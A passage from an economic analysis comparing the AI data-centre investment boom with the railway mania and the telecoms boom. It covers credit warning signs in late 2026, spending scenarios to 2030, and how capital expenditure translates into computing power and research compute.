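Unlike the other figures in its column, Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.8% consists mostly of investment that has not happened yet. He multiplied the data-centre capacity that companies have announced or planned by its current cost per megawatt. Doing the same for railways in November 1845, with the £563 million of new projects spread over eight years, would have predicted investment of about 13% of GDP a year. The actual average was 3.8%. Announced plans overstate construction in a boom because several companies plan for the same customers and many plans never get funding. The AI projects may be more reliable because much richer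 companies back many of them, but it is still unfair to compare planned AI investment with actual investment in earlier booms.

The size of a boom is also a poor guide to whether it will end in a crash. The interstate highways took a larger share of GDP than telecoms did, for 18 years, and no crash followed. Taxes paid for the highways, so the funding didn't depend on lenders or shareholders who could lose confidence.

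### Whether a bubble can be worth having

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, argued in 2002 that bubbles have a useful role. In her account, investors pour money into a new technology, overbuild its infrastructure and suffer a crash. Over a longer period, ordinary businesses then learn to use what the investors left behind. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, made the related argument in 2012 that prudent investors will not pay for a network with no precedent, since nobody can calculate its return. Speculators will pay for it because they hope to sell their shares at a higher price.

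This can be true even when investors lose most of their money. Suppose a railway costs £100,000, its future profits are worth £40,000, and passengers gain £70,000 from faster travel beyond what they pay in fares. The owners lose £60,000, but the country gains £10,000. If another company already serves the same towns, the extra benefit to passengers may be only £20,000, and the country loses £40,000. The case for the mania therefore depends on how many of its lines were duplicates. Campbell cites research by the historian Mark Casson, who found that there were far too many.

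Britain's railway network was wasteful, but it may have been the best the country could manage. Odlyzko (2016) argues that most people in the 1840s misunderstood how railways affected the economy, so central planners would probably have built an even less efficient system.

A fair test also needs an estimate of how quickly Britain would have built its railways without a mania. Between 1852 and 1860, when investors were cautious, Britain opened about 390 miles of railway a year. At that pace, the network that existed in 1850 would have taken almost 12 years to build from 1843, instead of seven. By this rough measure, Britain would still have built the network without the mania, but about five years later. Having it earlier benefited passengers considerably.

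The argument also relies on technologies that survived. In the British investment boom of the mid-1820s, investors lent about £25 million to foreign governments, mostly in Latin America, and put nearly £18 million into new companies, many of them in mining. Almost all the loans defaulted and most of the companies failed. The boom left no network that later generations could use, and nobody cites it as a productive bubble. A list of bubbles that financed railways, electricity and the internet contains only successes because whoever compiled it already knew which technologies would matter.

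Janeway adds that a bubble does less harm when shareholders bear the losses than when banks do, because a bank that loses money also cuts its lending to other borrowers. This is partly why the telecoms crash caused less widespread damage than the mortgage crash of 2008. AI investment was closer to the less harmful case in 2024 than in 2026, by which time the cloud companies had turned to borrowing.

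### What does not carry over to AI

Railways and fibre remained usable even when demand came late. A line that opened too early in 1848 could still carry traffic in 1860, and a company could leave fibre dark for years and then connect it. AI chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If a chip has a working life of five years and stands idle for three, its owner has lost most of what it could have earned. Only the buildings and power connections, which account for about a third of spending in the AI boom, could help a later generation. In 2026 spending on them was about 0.8% of American GDP, the same as the average for the whole telecoms boom.

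This weakens the productive-bubble argument for AI, though not completely, because knowledge also lasts. Methods that researchers develop on today's chips will still work on the next generation, and workers who learn to use AI will keep the skill after the company that taught them fails.

The main buyers are also much stronger financially than their predecessors. The railways of 1845 depended on individuals who had promised more than they could easily pay, and the telecoms entrants of 2000 depended on lenders. Microsoft and Alphabet can use profits from other businesses to finish their projects. OpenAI and CoreWeave are more like the telecoms entrants because they need outside money.

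Profits do not prevent overbuilding, however. The established railways of the 1840s were profitable, yet they built many of the worst new lines because they feared that competitors would take their territory. Their earnings let them keep building for longer before anyone stopped them. A rich company can make the same mistake, with less risk to its lenders but larger losses for its shareholders.

The largest difference is that AI developers have to keep spending on computing to improve their product. Trains carried more people in 1855 than in 1847, although investment had fallen by three quarters, because the track was already there. Internet companies could multiply the capacity of an existing cable by changing the equipment at its ends. If AI investment fell by three quarters, customers could keep using today's models, and more people would probably use them as prices dropped. But with fewer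 new chips, developers would have less computing power to develop the next model. The growth in railway traffic and internet use after each crash is therefore good evidence that people would keep adopting AI, but not that AI would keep improving at the same speed.

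## Reading the signs of a correction and setting out spending scenarios

By early December 2026, AI had not had a correction, meaning a sustained fall in investment. Chip shares had fallen steeply and some lenders had lost confidence in the weaker builders, but the largest companies still planned to spend more. The second half of 2026 is therefore useful for working out which signs to trust.

### From June to December 2026

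AI companies borrowed heavily until the summer, then cut back sharply. 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”* cites Morgan Stanley figures showing that companies worldwide sold $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only about $23 billion in September, when AI companies sold no highly rated bonds in the American market.

Lenders appear to have remained willing to lend despite the drop in borrowing. Riskier borrowers still raised about $14 billion in September, including some $10 billion for SoftBank. The companies that didn't borrow were mostly strong ones that had already borrowed a lot. Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause and attributed it to early borrowing, political resistance to data centres and a jump in interest rates that forced some projects to renegotiate. It expected borrowing to recover in the fourth quarter.

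Borrowing did recover. Morgan Stanley counted $466 billion of AI debt by the end of September, and EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a market estimate of $599 billion by late November. If the two totals cover the same kinds of debt, which is uncertain, companies raised about $133 billion in two months.

CoreWeave's problems were more serious. It sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by the week ending 16 October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) reports an average yield of 8.41% for risky American companies. Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance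 that CoreWeave would miss its obligations.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. If government bonds yield 5%, CoreWeave's lenders were earning an extra 10 percentage points a year. If they would lose 60% of their money in a default, a default risk of about 17% a year would cancel out that premium, which implies a roughly 60% chance of default over five years. But lenders also want a reward for taking risk. If that reward made up three of the ten points, the implied five-year chance of default would be about 46%.

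*AI債務市場急凍* (吳承岳, 2026) reports that traders quoted an $18 billion loan for Oracle's New Mexico data centre at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September. The banks that made the loan would have lost $1.8 billion if they had sold all of it at 90 cents. S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

On 30 October, S&P kept Meta's rating at AA- but changed its outlook from stable to negative, which means it may lower the rating later. *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (Estrada, 2026) gives the forecasts behind the decision. S&P expects Meta's capital expenditure to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028. It expects free cash flow to be negative in all three years, by a total of $132 billion. Meta disputes S&P's doubts about its AI revenue and points to stronger engagement and better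 returns for advertisers.

The Democrats' win in the midterm elections on 3 November made investors fear new limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes the sell-off two days later, when Nvidia fell 9% and CoreWeave 12%, but Amazon only 2.5%. By mid-November, companies that supply data centres had lost $4.2 trillion of market value since June. EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026) notes that they had gained $9.4 trillion in the year before the decline, so most people who had invested in them in mid-2025 were still ahead.

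The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in a report on 18 November that "a shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing" (quoted in Xinhua, *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics*, 2026). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes it hard to judge real demand. The ECB described a vulnerability but gave no date for a fall, so its warning is a reason to watch the debt markets more closely rather than a forecast.

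### Anthropic's share sale

On 19 November, the day after the ECB's warning, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. The Associated Press called it the biggest initial public offering ever, and the shares rose 17% on their first day. Faisal (2026), in *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market*, reports that an index of chip companies lost 17.1% that week, its worst since 2001. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to *Fortune*.

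The sale is strong evidence that investors still had money for AI, but much weaker evidence that a data-centre builder can get a loan. Anthropic's shareholders can make many times their original stake if the company succeeds, while CoreWeave's lenders earn only the agreed interest however well CoreWeave does. When the future becomes less certain, shares in a fast-growing company can therefore remain attractive after investors have lost interest in the debt of the companies that supply its data centres.

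The money will also pay for computing. It equals about a tenth of what the large cloud companies plan to spend in 2026, and Anthropic has already promised its suppliers far more than that. The sale therefore makes some of the cloud companies' expected revenue more secure.

Markets were still unsettled in December. Chip shares had dropped by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had done so two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). They recovered in early December, then fell 6.4% in one day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

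### When lenders refuse weak borrowers and welcome strong ones

Microsoft can easily borrow $25 billion, while CoreWeave's bonds yield 15%. This difference may simply mean that lenders are assessing risk properly. CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more but rents out the space for shorter periods, so it has to find new customers several times before each lease ends, and a careful lender would take that into account.

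Credit may instead be starting to contract. Lenders usually turn away the weakest borrowers first, so the early stage of a broad contraction would look just like the market in October 2026.

The strong companies' next moves can help tell these apart. If they take over the abandoned projects, the same data centres get built under different owners; if they don't, total investment falls. Reuters cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, three smaller builders. Microsoft has also pulled out of Nscale's first British data centre, where the electricity grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. Neither decision shows that Microsoft wants less computing, because a careful customer with growing needs would also drop a site that had no power.

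The weak borrowers are too small to cause a correction alone. CoreWeave, three similar firms and xAI together spent only a tenth as much as the large cloud companies in 2025. But they account for a larger share of the capacity planned for later years. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that has not yet completed a data centre, needs $174 billion to deliver what it has promised, mostly to OpenAI. Its plan to sell shares is on hold. Parekh reports that Nebius needs roughly $250 billion and has raised perhaps a fifth of it.

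Strong companies can also weaken themselves by taking over these projects. S&P expects Meta's debt, including leases, to grow from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times, the limit for its current rating, as early as 2027. Morgan Stanley is less worried about the highly rated cloud companies as a group. It calculates that they hold $1.32 of cash for every dollar of debt, and considers them largely insensitive to high interest rates.

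### How one customer's cut can spread without a default

Suppose Microsoft, which provided about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, honours all its contracts but announces that it will sign no more. CoreWeave's income stays the same that day, but its expected income for 2030 falls, and some of its loans and leases run longer than its customer contracts.

Lenders react to a borrower's expected income. Suppose a CoreWeave bond has five years left and pays $10 a year on a face value of $100. If investors start to demand a 15% return instead of 10%, its price drops to about $83. A fund that holds the bond has then lost about 17%, even though CoreWeave has not missed a payment. If the fund's own investors withdraw money, it may have to sell other bonds, including those of unrelated data centres. The next developer that wants to borrow then has to offer a higher interest rate, and may cancel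 its project.

Schmedders argues that a slowdown can become a more serious downturn because apparently separate investments depend on the same few customers. In a mild example from October, S&P's change of outlook on Meta also affected the debt of Hyperion and the El Paso campus.

A supplier's sales can fall sharply when a customer only slows its expansion. If a cloud company has 100,000 chips, replaces 20,000 a year and plans to add 40,000 more, it orders 60,000. If it decides to add only 20,000, it orders 40,000, so the chip maker loses a third of its sales to that customer even though the customer's stock of chips still grows by 20%. This is one reason suppliers' shares fell so much further than Amazon's on 5 November. Shares in Corning, which makes fibre-optic cable, and Comfort Systems, which installs cooling, had lost about half their peak value by mid-November.

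The losses can then return to the cloud companies. Nvidia would have to start paying out on its promise to CoreWeave. AI developers would find it harder to raise money from shareholders, so they would have less to spend on computing. OpenAI has reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. If it later rents less computing from Microsoft and Oracle, those two companies would have a reason to cut their own plans again.

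CoreWeave's lenders would lose little if another company took the capacity that Microsoft turns down. Anthropic may do so while computing is scarce enough that it pays extra for capacity at short notice. The same cut by Microsoft could be very damaging in a glut.

Regulators would struggle to trace the losses. According to EconoTimes, the Bank of England warns that special purpose vehicles and circular financing can hide who bears the risk. The Federal Reserve lists mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks among those that could lose money.

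### Ranking the warning signs

The table ranks five indicators by how early and how reliably they should signal a fall in AI investment. The ranking is a judgement, because AI investment has not yet had a correction to test it against.

| Indicator | Earliness | Reliability | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit spreads | 1st | 4th | Very wide for CoreWeave, still narrow for strong companies |
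| Chip rental prices | 2nd | 3rd | High for computing at short notice |
| Refinancing | 3rd | 2nd | Harder for weak borrowers, easy for strong ones |
| Cancelled projects | 4th | 5th | At least 47 delayed, withdrawn or blocked |
| Spending guidance | 5th | 1st | Mostly rising |

Credit spreads react within hours, but they also react to rumours, new bond sales and fears about the whole economy. The spreads of the strong companies deserve more attention than CoreWeave's because those companies do most of the spending. S&P told 徐燕燕 that the leading cloud companies' spreads had widened between September 2025 and July 2026 but remained low.

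Chip rental prices are the best guide to whether there is too much computing capacity. A chip that costs $30,000 and lasts five years must earn about $7,900 a year after running costs to return 10%. If customers rent it 80% of the time, it must earn $1.13 an hour after those costs. When rents stay below that level, a company has no reason to buy another such chip. But rents for older chips also fall whenever better ones appear, so an analyst should compare the price of the same amount of computing work. Many rental contracts are private, which makes these prices harder to track.

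A failed refinancing is stronger evidence of a correction than a fall in bond prices, because a borrower whose loan falls due needs new cash by a fixed date. This is particularly true if the data centre is finished and has tenants. The evidence often comes late, since many AI loans don't mature for several years, but builders that need a new loan to finish construction will run into this problem sooner.

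Cancelled projects are poor evidence of a correction. Parekh cites a count by the data firm RegLayer of at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of planned American capacity is credible. More than 1,000 communities have tried to restrict AI construction. Cancelling a site because it lacks power or a permit may reduce future supply without any fall in demand, which would raise rents on chips already running. Developers also announce more sites than they intend to build. A cancellation is much more worrying if the site had power and a permit but its tenant left.

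Spending guidance (what companies tell investors they plan to spend) is the most reliable sign because these companies place the orders. It is also the slowest, since it usually changes only once a quarter. In October, none of the large cloud companies lowered its plans for lack of demand. If two or more did, that would be better evidence of a correction than any share-price fall in 2026.

### False alarms

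The table leaves out share prices because falls in them have so often been false alarms. In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. In April 2025 American tariffs caused another sharp fall in share prices. The large cloud companies still spent 69% more that year than in 2024.

Chip shares lost more than $1 trillion in June 2026, after Broadcom disappointed investors with its AI forecast and a strong jobs report revived fears of higher interest rates, according to Tech Times' *AI Chip Stock Selloff Erased $1 Trillion* (2026). AI companies sold a record amount of debt the same month. By October, the four biggest spenders had raised their combined spending plans for the year by between $30 billion and $50 billion.

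Credit markets have also given false alarms. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developer Applied Digital paid 10% in November 2025 to borrow for a data centre that CoreWeave would use, and 7% in June 2026. Anyone who took the 10% rate as the start of a crash would have been wrong about the next six months, although CoreWeave's own bonds were in much worse trouble by October.

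A warning sign that seems wrong after six months may only have been early. British railway shares peaked in August 1845, but railway investment kept rising until 1847 before it collapsed. Investment could also keep rising after autumn 2026, because companies have already ordered much of what they will build in 2027. If those orders explain most of the rise in capital expenditure in 2027, the rise would be weak evidence against a correction in 2028.

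### Three scenarios to 2030

The scenarios cover the yearly capital expenditure of the large cloud companies. They start from $750 billion in 2026, a round number slightly below the $785 billion that recent company forecasts imply. In the boom scenario, spending reaches $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then grows by 20% a year. In the plateau scenario, it stays at $750 billion. In the correction scenario, it halves by 2028, falling by the same percentage each year, and then grows by 10% a year.

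| Scenario ($bn) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 750 | 1,100 | 1,320 | 1,584 | 1,901 | 5,905 |
| Plateau | 750 | 750 | 750 | 750 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Correction | 750 | 530 | 375 | 413 | 454 | 1,772 |

The boom scenario is close to what analysts already expect. Before the October results, the consensus forecast for 2027 spending was $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion, and Morgan Stanley forecast $1.4 trillion for the five large cloud companies plus SpaceX. S&P expects these six companies to invest more than $7 trillion from 2025 to 2030. The boom scenario totals $7.0 trillion over the same period, excluding SpaceX.

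The boom requires AI revenue to keep growing fast and outside investors to keep funding part of the spending. The five companies' operating cash flow ran at an annual rate of about $724 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if that cash flow grows by 20% a year, spending in the boom would exceed it by about $230 billion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion over four years, before any dividends.

The plateau could result from a shortage of money or of places to build. The companies could pay for nearly all of the $750 billion a year from their current operating cash, so if lenders and new shareholders withdrew and nothing else changed, spending would end up near the plateau. Oracle would have to cut deeply, but Microsoft could spend more. Limits on construction could have the same result. UBS analysts estimated that possible pauses put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected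 in 2028. The market strategist Ed Yardeni, whom Estrada cites, thinks limits on capital, power and political support could make the boom last longer. They might do so by preventing the glut that would otherwise end it.

For a correction to happen, the companies would have to stop believing that new chips will pay for themselves, or lose much of the cash that their other businesses bring in. Nervous lenders alone would not be enough. Cheaper rival models could drive down AI prices, or progress could slow, leaving customers no reason to pay more. A recession could reduce advertising and cloud sales. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, told an interviewer that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed at their current level for more than a quarter or two. Higher rates add little to the yearly cost of a chip, so they would probably hurt the companies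 by weakening customer demand and share prices.

In the correction scenario, spending falls slightly faster than it did after earlier booms. Railway investment fell by 44% in the two years after its peak, and American telecoms spending took three years to halve. AI companies could cut faster because they replace chips often and can stop buying new ones. But Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments, and contracts like these could push more of the fall into 2028. Spending in that year would still be about $375 billion, almost exactly what the companies spent in 2025.

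Spending may follow a combination of these scenarios. For example, S&P expects Meta's spending to grow by about 60% in 2027 and 12% in 2028 and then level off, which would be a boom followed by a plateau at a much higher level.

These three paths have no published probabilities. The nearest equivalent is Wachter and Wachter's moderate case, in which investment settles close to where the correction scenario ends. They assumed a 25% chance for this case rather than estimating it. The case involves no financial crisis, so the 25% is not the probability of a crash.

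## Converting spending into computing power

Halving AI investment by 2028, as in the correction scenario, would not halve the world's computing power. Chips that companies have already bought keep running, and each dollar they spend later buys more computing. The stock at the end of a year is the previous year's stock, less retirements, plus new purchases:

K(t) = K(t−1) − R(t) + c × I(t) × p(t)

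K is the stock of computing power, and R is the part that companies retire during the year. I is the capital expenditure of the large cloud companies, c is worldwide spending on AI chips per dollar of I, and p is the computing power that a dollar of chips buys.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

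### Values for the calculation

Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 million and 16 million were running, because new chips take time to install.

Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. That share, 68%, is too high for c because it includes networking and the rest of each server, while the measure of performance per dollar covers only the AI chip. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for AI chips alone add up to $196 billion worldwide in 2025, about half of the five large cloud companies' $381 billion of capital expenditure, so c is about 0.5. Some of those chips went to other buyers, and the calculation assumes that these buyers raise and cut their orders in step with the five companies.

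The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so $196 billion bought about 13 million H100-equivalents, or 68,000 per $1 billion. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, and by 45% in nominal dollars, which the spending scenarios use. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, while those bought in 2025 were 91% better value than the 2024 chips because Nvidia had introduced a new generation. A forecast using the average growth rate is therefore more reliable over five years than for any single year.

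The main calculation assumes that chips have a working life of five years. Companies use different figures in their accounts, and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes only three years.

### The three scenarios

In every scenario, the large cloud companies spend $750 billion in 2026. Half of that, $375 billion, goes to chips, and each $1 billion buys about 98,600 H100-equivalents. These purchases add 37 million H100-equivalents to the stock, bringing it to 57 million.

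| Stock at end of year (million H100-equivalents) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 57 | 136 | 271 | 504 | 905 | 100% |
| Plateau | 57 | 111 | 187 | 294 | 445 | 67% |
| Correction | 57 | 95 | 132 | 189 | 275 | 48% |

In the correction, spending falls by 29% a year, but the stock of computing power more than doubles between 2026 and 2028. Better chips almost exactly offset the fall in spending, so companies add 37 million to 39 million H100-equivalents in each of the three years. The stock's growth still slows from 185% in 2026 to 39% in 2028, and by 2030 the stock is less than a third of what it is in the boom.

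These figures count chips when companies buy them. If chips come into use three months after purchase, about 800 million would be running at the end of 2030 in the boom and 250 million in the correction.

A dollar would probably buy less computing power in a boom and more in a correction. Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make, so it could cut prices in a slump. Google's costs indicate how far prices could fall. Google pays its manufacturing partners for its own chips and gets about two and a half times as much peak performance per dollar as buyers of Nvidia's GB300, though part of that difference may come from the chips' design.

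### Where the stock would start to shrink

The stock of computing power shrinks in any year when companies add less than they retire. If chips last five years, the chips retired in 2031 are those bought in 2026. A dollar in 2031 buys 6.4 times as much computing power as it did in 2026, so replacing the retired chips' computing power takes only 16% of what they cost. The table shows the spending needed to keep the stock from shrinking under other assumptions, including the 30% annual improvement that Epoch AI has used as a longer-run rate.

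| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Chips last three years | Chips last five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 46% | 27% |
| 45% | 33% | 16% |

Under the main assumptions, the stock of computing power would shrink in 2031 only if spending fell below about $117 billion, less than the companies spent in 2022. With three-year chips and gains of 30%, the stock is most at risk of shrinking in 2029, when the large purchases of 2026 wear out, and the threshold is about $340 billion. Spending that year is $413 billion in the correction scenario, so the stock grows by only 8%.

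A deeper fall of 77%, like that in British railway investment after 1847, would reduce spending to about $170 billion. At that level in 2029, the stock of computing power would shrink under either rate of improvement if chips lasted three years, but not if they lasted five.

Owners also decide when to retire a chip. During a boom, they may remove working chips to free electricity for better ones. In a slump they have less reason to, so chips would stay in use longer while fewer new ones were being bought.

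### Whether larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that computing power would grow more slowly even if investors remained willing to pay. Investors who are unsure of the returns expand in stages, waiting to see what each stage earns, and each stage takes longer to build than the last. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five.

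Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing power, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the accumulating delays to postpone this to about 2035.

Construction has gone faster than that so far. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, to about $50 billion. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but its *Trends in AI* (2026) now forecasts that the campus will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice as many as today's largest data centre. The forecast covers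 the first phase, so the whole campus could still finish late.

Gigawatt data centres now take about 2.1 years to build, which is within the range Epoch AI gave in 2025. But Epoch AI counts the 2.1 years from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun on the site, so the figure excludes the time spent finding land, power and money, which the 2025 estimate included.

Developers have also avoided some of the delay by building data centres in parallel, since building ten at once need not take longer than building one. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and Fluidstack used several developers in different power markets, so they did not have to wait for one company to prepare every site. Chip factories are harder to speed up this way because even the first new one takes four years or more, and that part of the prediction has barely been tested.

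The rule would matter most in the boom, where the stock grows 16-fold between 2026 and 2030. That growth would add about 1.2 years of delay and leave roughly 460 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 instead of 905 million. The plateau reaches almost as many, 445 million, with spending that suppliers have already shown they can handle. If Epoch AI is right about lead times, most of the extra money in a boom would either buy computing that arrives after 2030 or just raise prices.

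### Shortages of money and shortages of equipment

Judging by prices and deliveries, equipment was a tighter limit than money in 2026. The price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% by May, and Microsoft lowered its spending forecast because its suppliers delivered late. If money had been the tighter limit, suppliers would have had unsold equipment and cut their prices.

Scarce parts can make up a small share of a data centre's cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by the research firm Bernstein that generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, and chip factories and memory makers 3% to 4% each. Most buyers would pay double for memory, since that would raise the cost of the whole project by only about 4%, whereas the rest of the investment earns nothing if the memory does not arrive. Extra money helps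 one buyer get ahead of another long before it increases the supply.

A power shortage leaves companies with chips they cannot switch on, which widens the gap between computing power sold and computing power in use. Shortages of memory and of packaging, the step that joins a processor to stacks of fast memory, limit how many chips companies can buy in the first place. Chip makers need about two years to expand an existing factory significantly, partly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

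The boom scenario would add about 40 gigawatts of server power in 2030, compared with 14 in 2026, assuming $44 billion a gigawatt and excluding the companies' pre-boom spending of about $150 billion a year. The United States uses about 480 gigawatts of electricity on average. The correction would add only about 5 gigawatts in 2028, too little for physical limits to matter much. Those limits would mainly slow the boom, which is one reason the real difference between the two scenarios is likely to be smaller than in the table.

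### Contracts that outlast confidence

In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's planned spending on computing at $518 billion or more over a decade. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that or had to pay it whether or not it used the computing. By 10 November, the company's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027.

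The next year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic's current annual revenue of about $68 billion. Together, the $131 billion it held before its share sale and the $81 billion from the sale would cover about two years of payments at the average rate to 2030, even with no revenue, though the company also has staff and other costs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it plans for a case near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

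Anthropic has committed to spend much more on compute than its customers have committed to spend with it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that contracted future revenue was about $10.8 billion in June.

Some of Anthropic's spending commitments are more binding than others. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. A late data centre therefore delays payment. The deals with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But the first of these deals set a fee of $1.25 billion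 a month and let either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic could therefore leave that deal by paying about $3.75 billion, or three months' fees.

Even a firm contract depends on the buyer staying solvent. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company reject many of its unfinished contracts, and the supplier then has to claim damages alongside other creditors.

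The large cloud companies have made commitments of their own to chip makers, builders and landlords. 董 reports a Bloomberg count of $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. The purchases alone exceed the $1.77 trillion that the five companies spend from 2027 to 2030 in the correction scenario. Some of the money is for electricity, films or consumer gadgets, and some contracts run for decades, so the purchase total does not directly conflict with the scenario's total. But in a correction that deep, the companies would probably have to renegotiate with suppliers as well as stop placing orders.

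These promises form a chain. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a customer but would still have to pay for the chips it had ordered to serve that customer. The computing power would exist anyway, and Google would have to find another use for it.

Half-finished sites also give companies a reason to keep spending. Suppose a company has spent $14 billion on the buildings and power for a one-gigawatt site and needs another $30 billion for the computing hardware. After sentiment turns, it expects the finished site to be worth only $35 billion. It would not start a $44 billion project for that return, but it should finish this one, because the remaining $30 billion buys something worth $35 billion. If the expected value fell to $25 billion, it should stop. In the first year or two of a correction, companies that filled existing sites instead of starting new ones could put a larger share of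 their money into chips, and the stock of computing power would grow faster than in the table.

### Research compute and computing for customers

Research compute can fall while total compute rises, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. The table uses the example of a developer with 100 units of computing and the same split.

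| What happens | For customers | For research | Change in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash runs short, and the developer cuts computing to 80 units | 50 | 30 | −40% |
| Customers need less, but contracts keep the total at 100 | 30 | 70 | +40% |
| Customers need less, the budget falls by 40%, and rents halve | 30 | 90 | +80% |

In the first case, investors withdraw while customers still want the product. The developer keeps the computing power that brings in revenue and makes the whole cut in research. Research is easy to cut quickly because it brings in no money that month.

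In the second case, the developer has to pay for computing that customers no longer want, so it can use it for experiments at almost no extra cost as long as it can keep paying. In the third case, the developer has no long contracts and a smaller budget, but it can rent 120 units for 60% of the old price.

The effects also depend on how a company initially divides its spending between research and customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Research made up 80% of the total, so a 20% overall cut that fell entirely on research would reduce it by 25%, not 40%. But a collapse in customer demand would free much less computing for research than it would at OpenAI.

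Rents for AI chips could fall a long way if demand collapsed. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. About $0.6 billion of that is for electricity, based on Epoch's figures for prices and use. Staff, repairs and taxes cost more, but most of the bill is the annual capital charge on servers and buildings, which the owner cannot avoid by switching them off. An owner with idle chips should therefore accept any rent above the running costs, even one too low to recover the purchase price.

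Developers with long contracts would benefit least, since they would still be paying the old prices. A university or a new company that rents by the month could do much more research on the same budget. Low rents would also be temporary, because they discourage new chip purchases, and after three to five years the chips from the boom would be worn out or far behind newer ones.

A correction caused by nervous lenders might not lower chip rents. If customers still wanted more computing power but builders could not borrow to add it, rents would rise, and research teams would have to outbid paying customers.

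### Who would hold the chips after a bankruptcy

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI found that the large cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. So if a developer failed, most of the chips it used would stay with the company that rented them out. Amazon, for example, could offer them to other customers the next day, although those customers might need time to adapt their software to the chips Amazon designs itself.

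The outcome is less simple for chips that belong to a special purpose vehicle. Anthropic's Google chips could pass to Broadcom or a buyer under the terms of Broadcom's backstop. If CoreWeave failed, its secured lenders would have claims on the chips, but they would need a data centre, power and staff to earn anything from them. The lenders would probably keep the business running or sell it whole. A dispute between landlords and lenders could leave chips idle for months, which would use up a much larger share of their useful life than of a railway's or a cable's.

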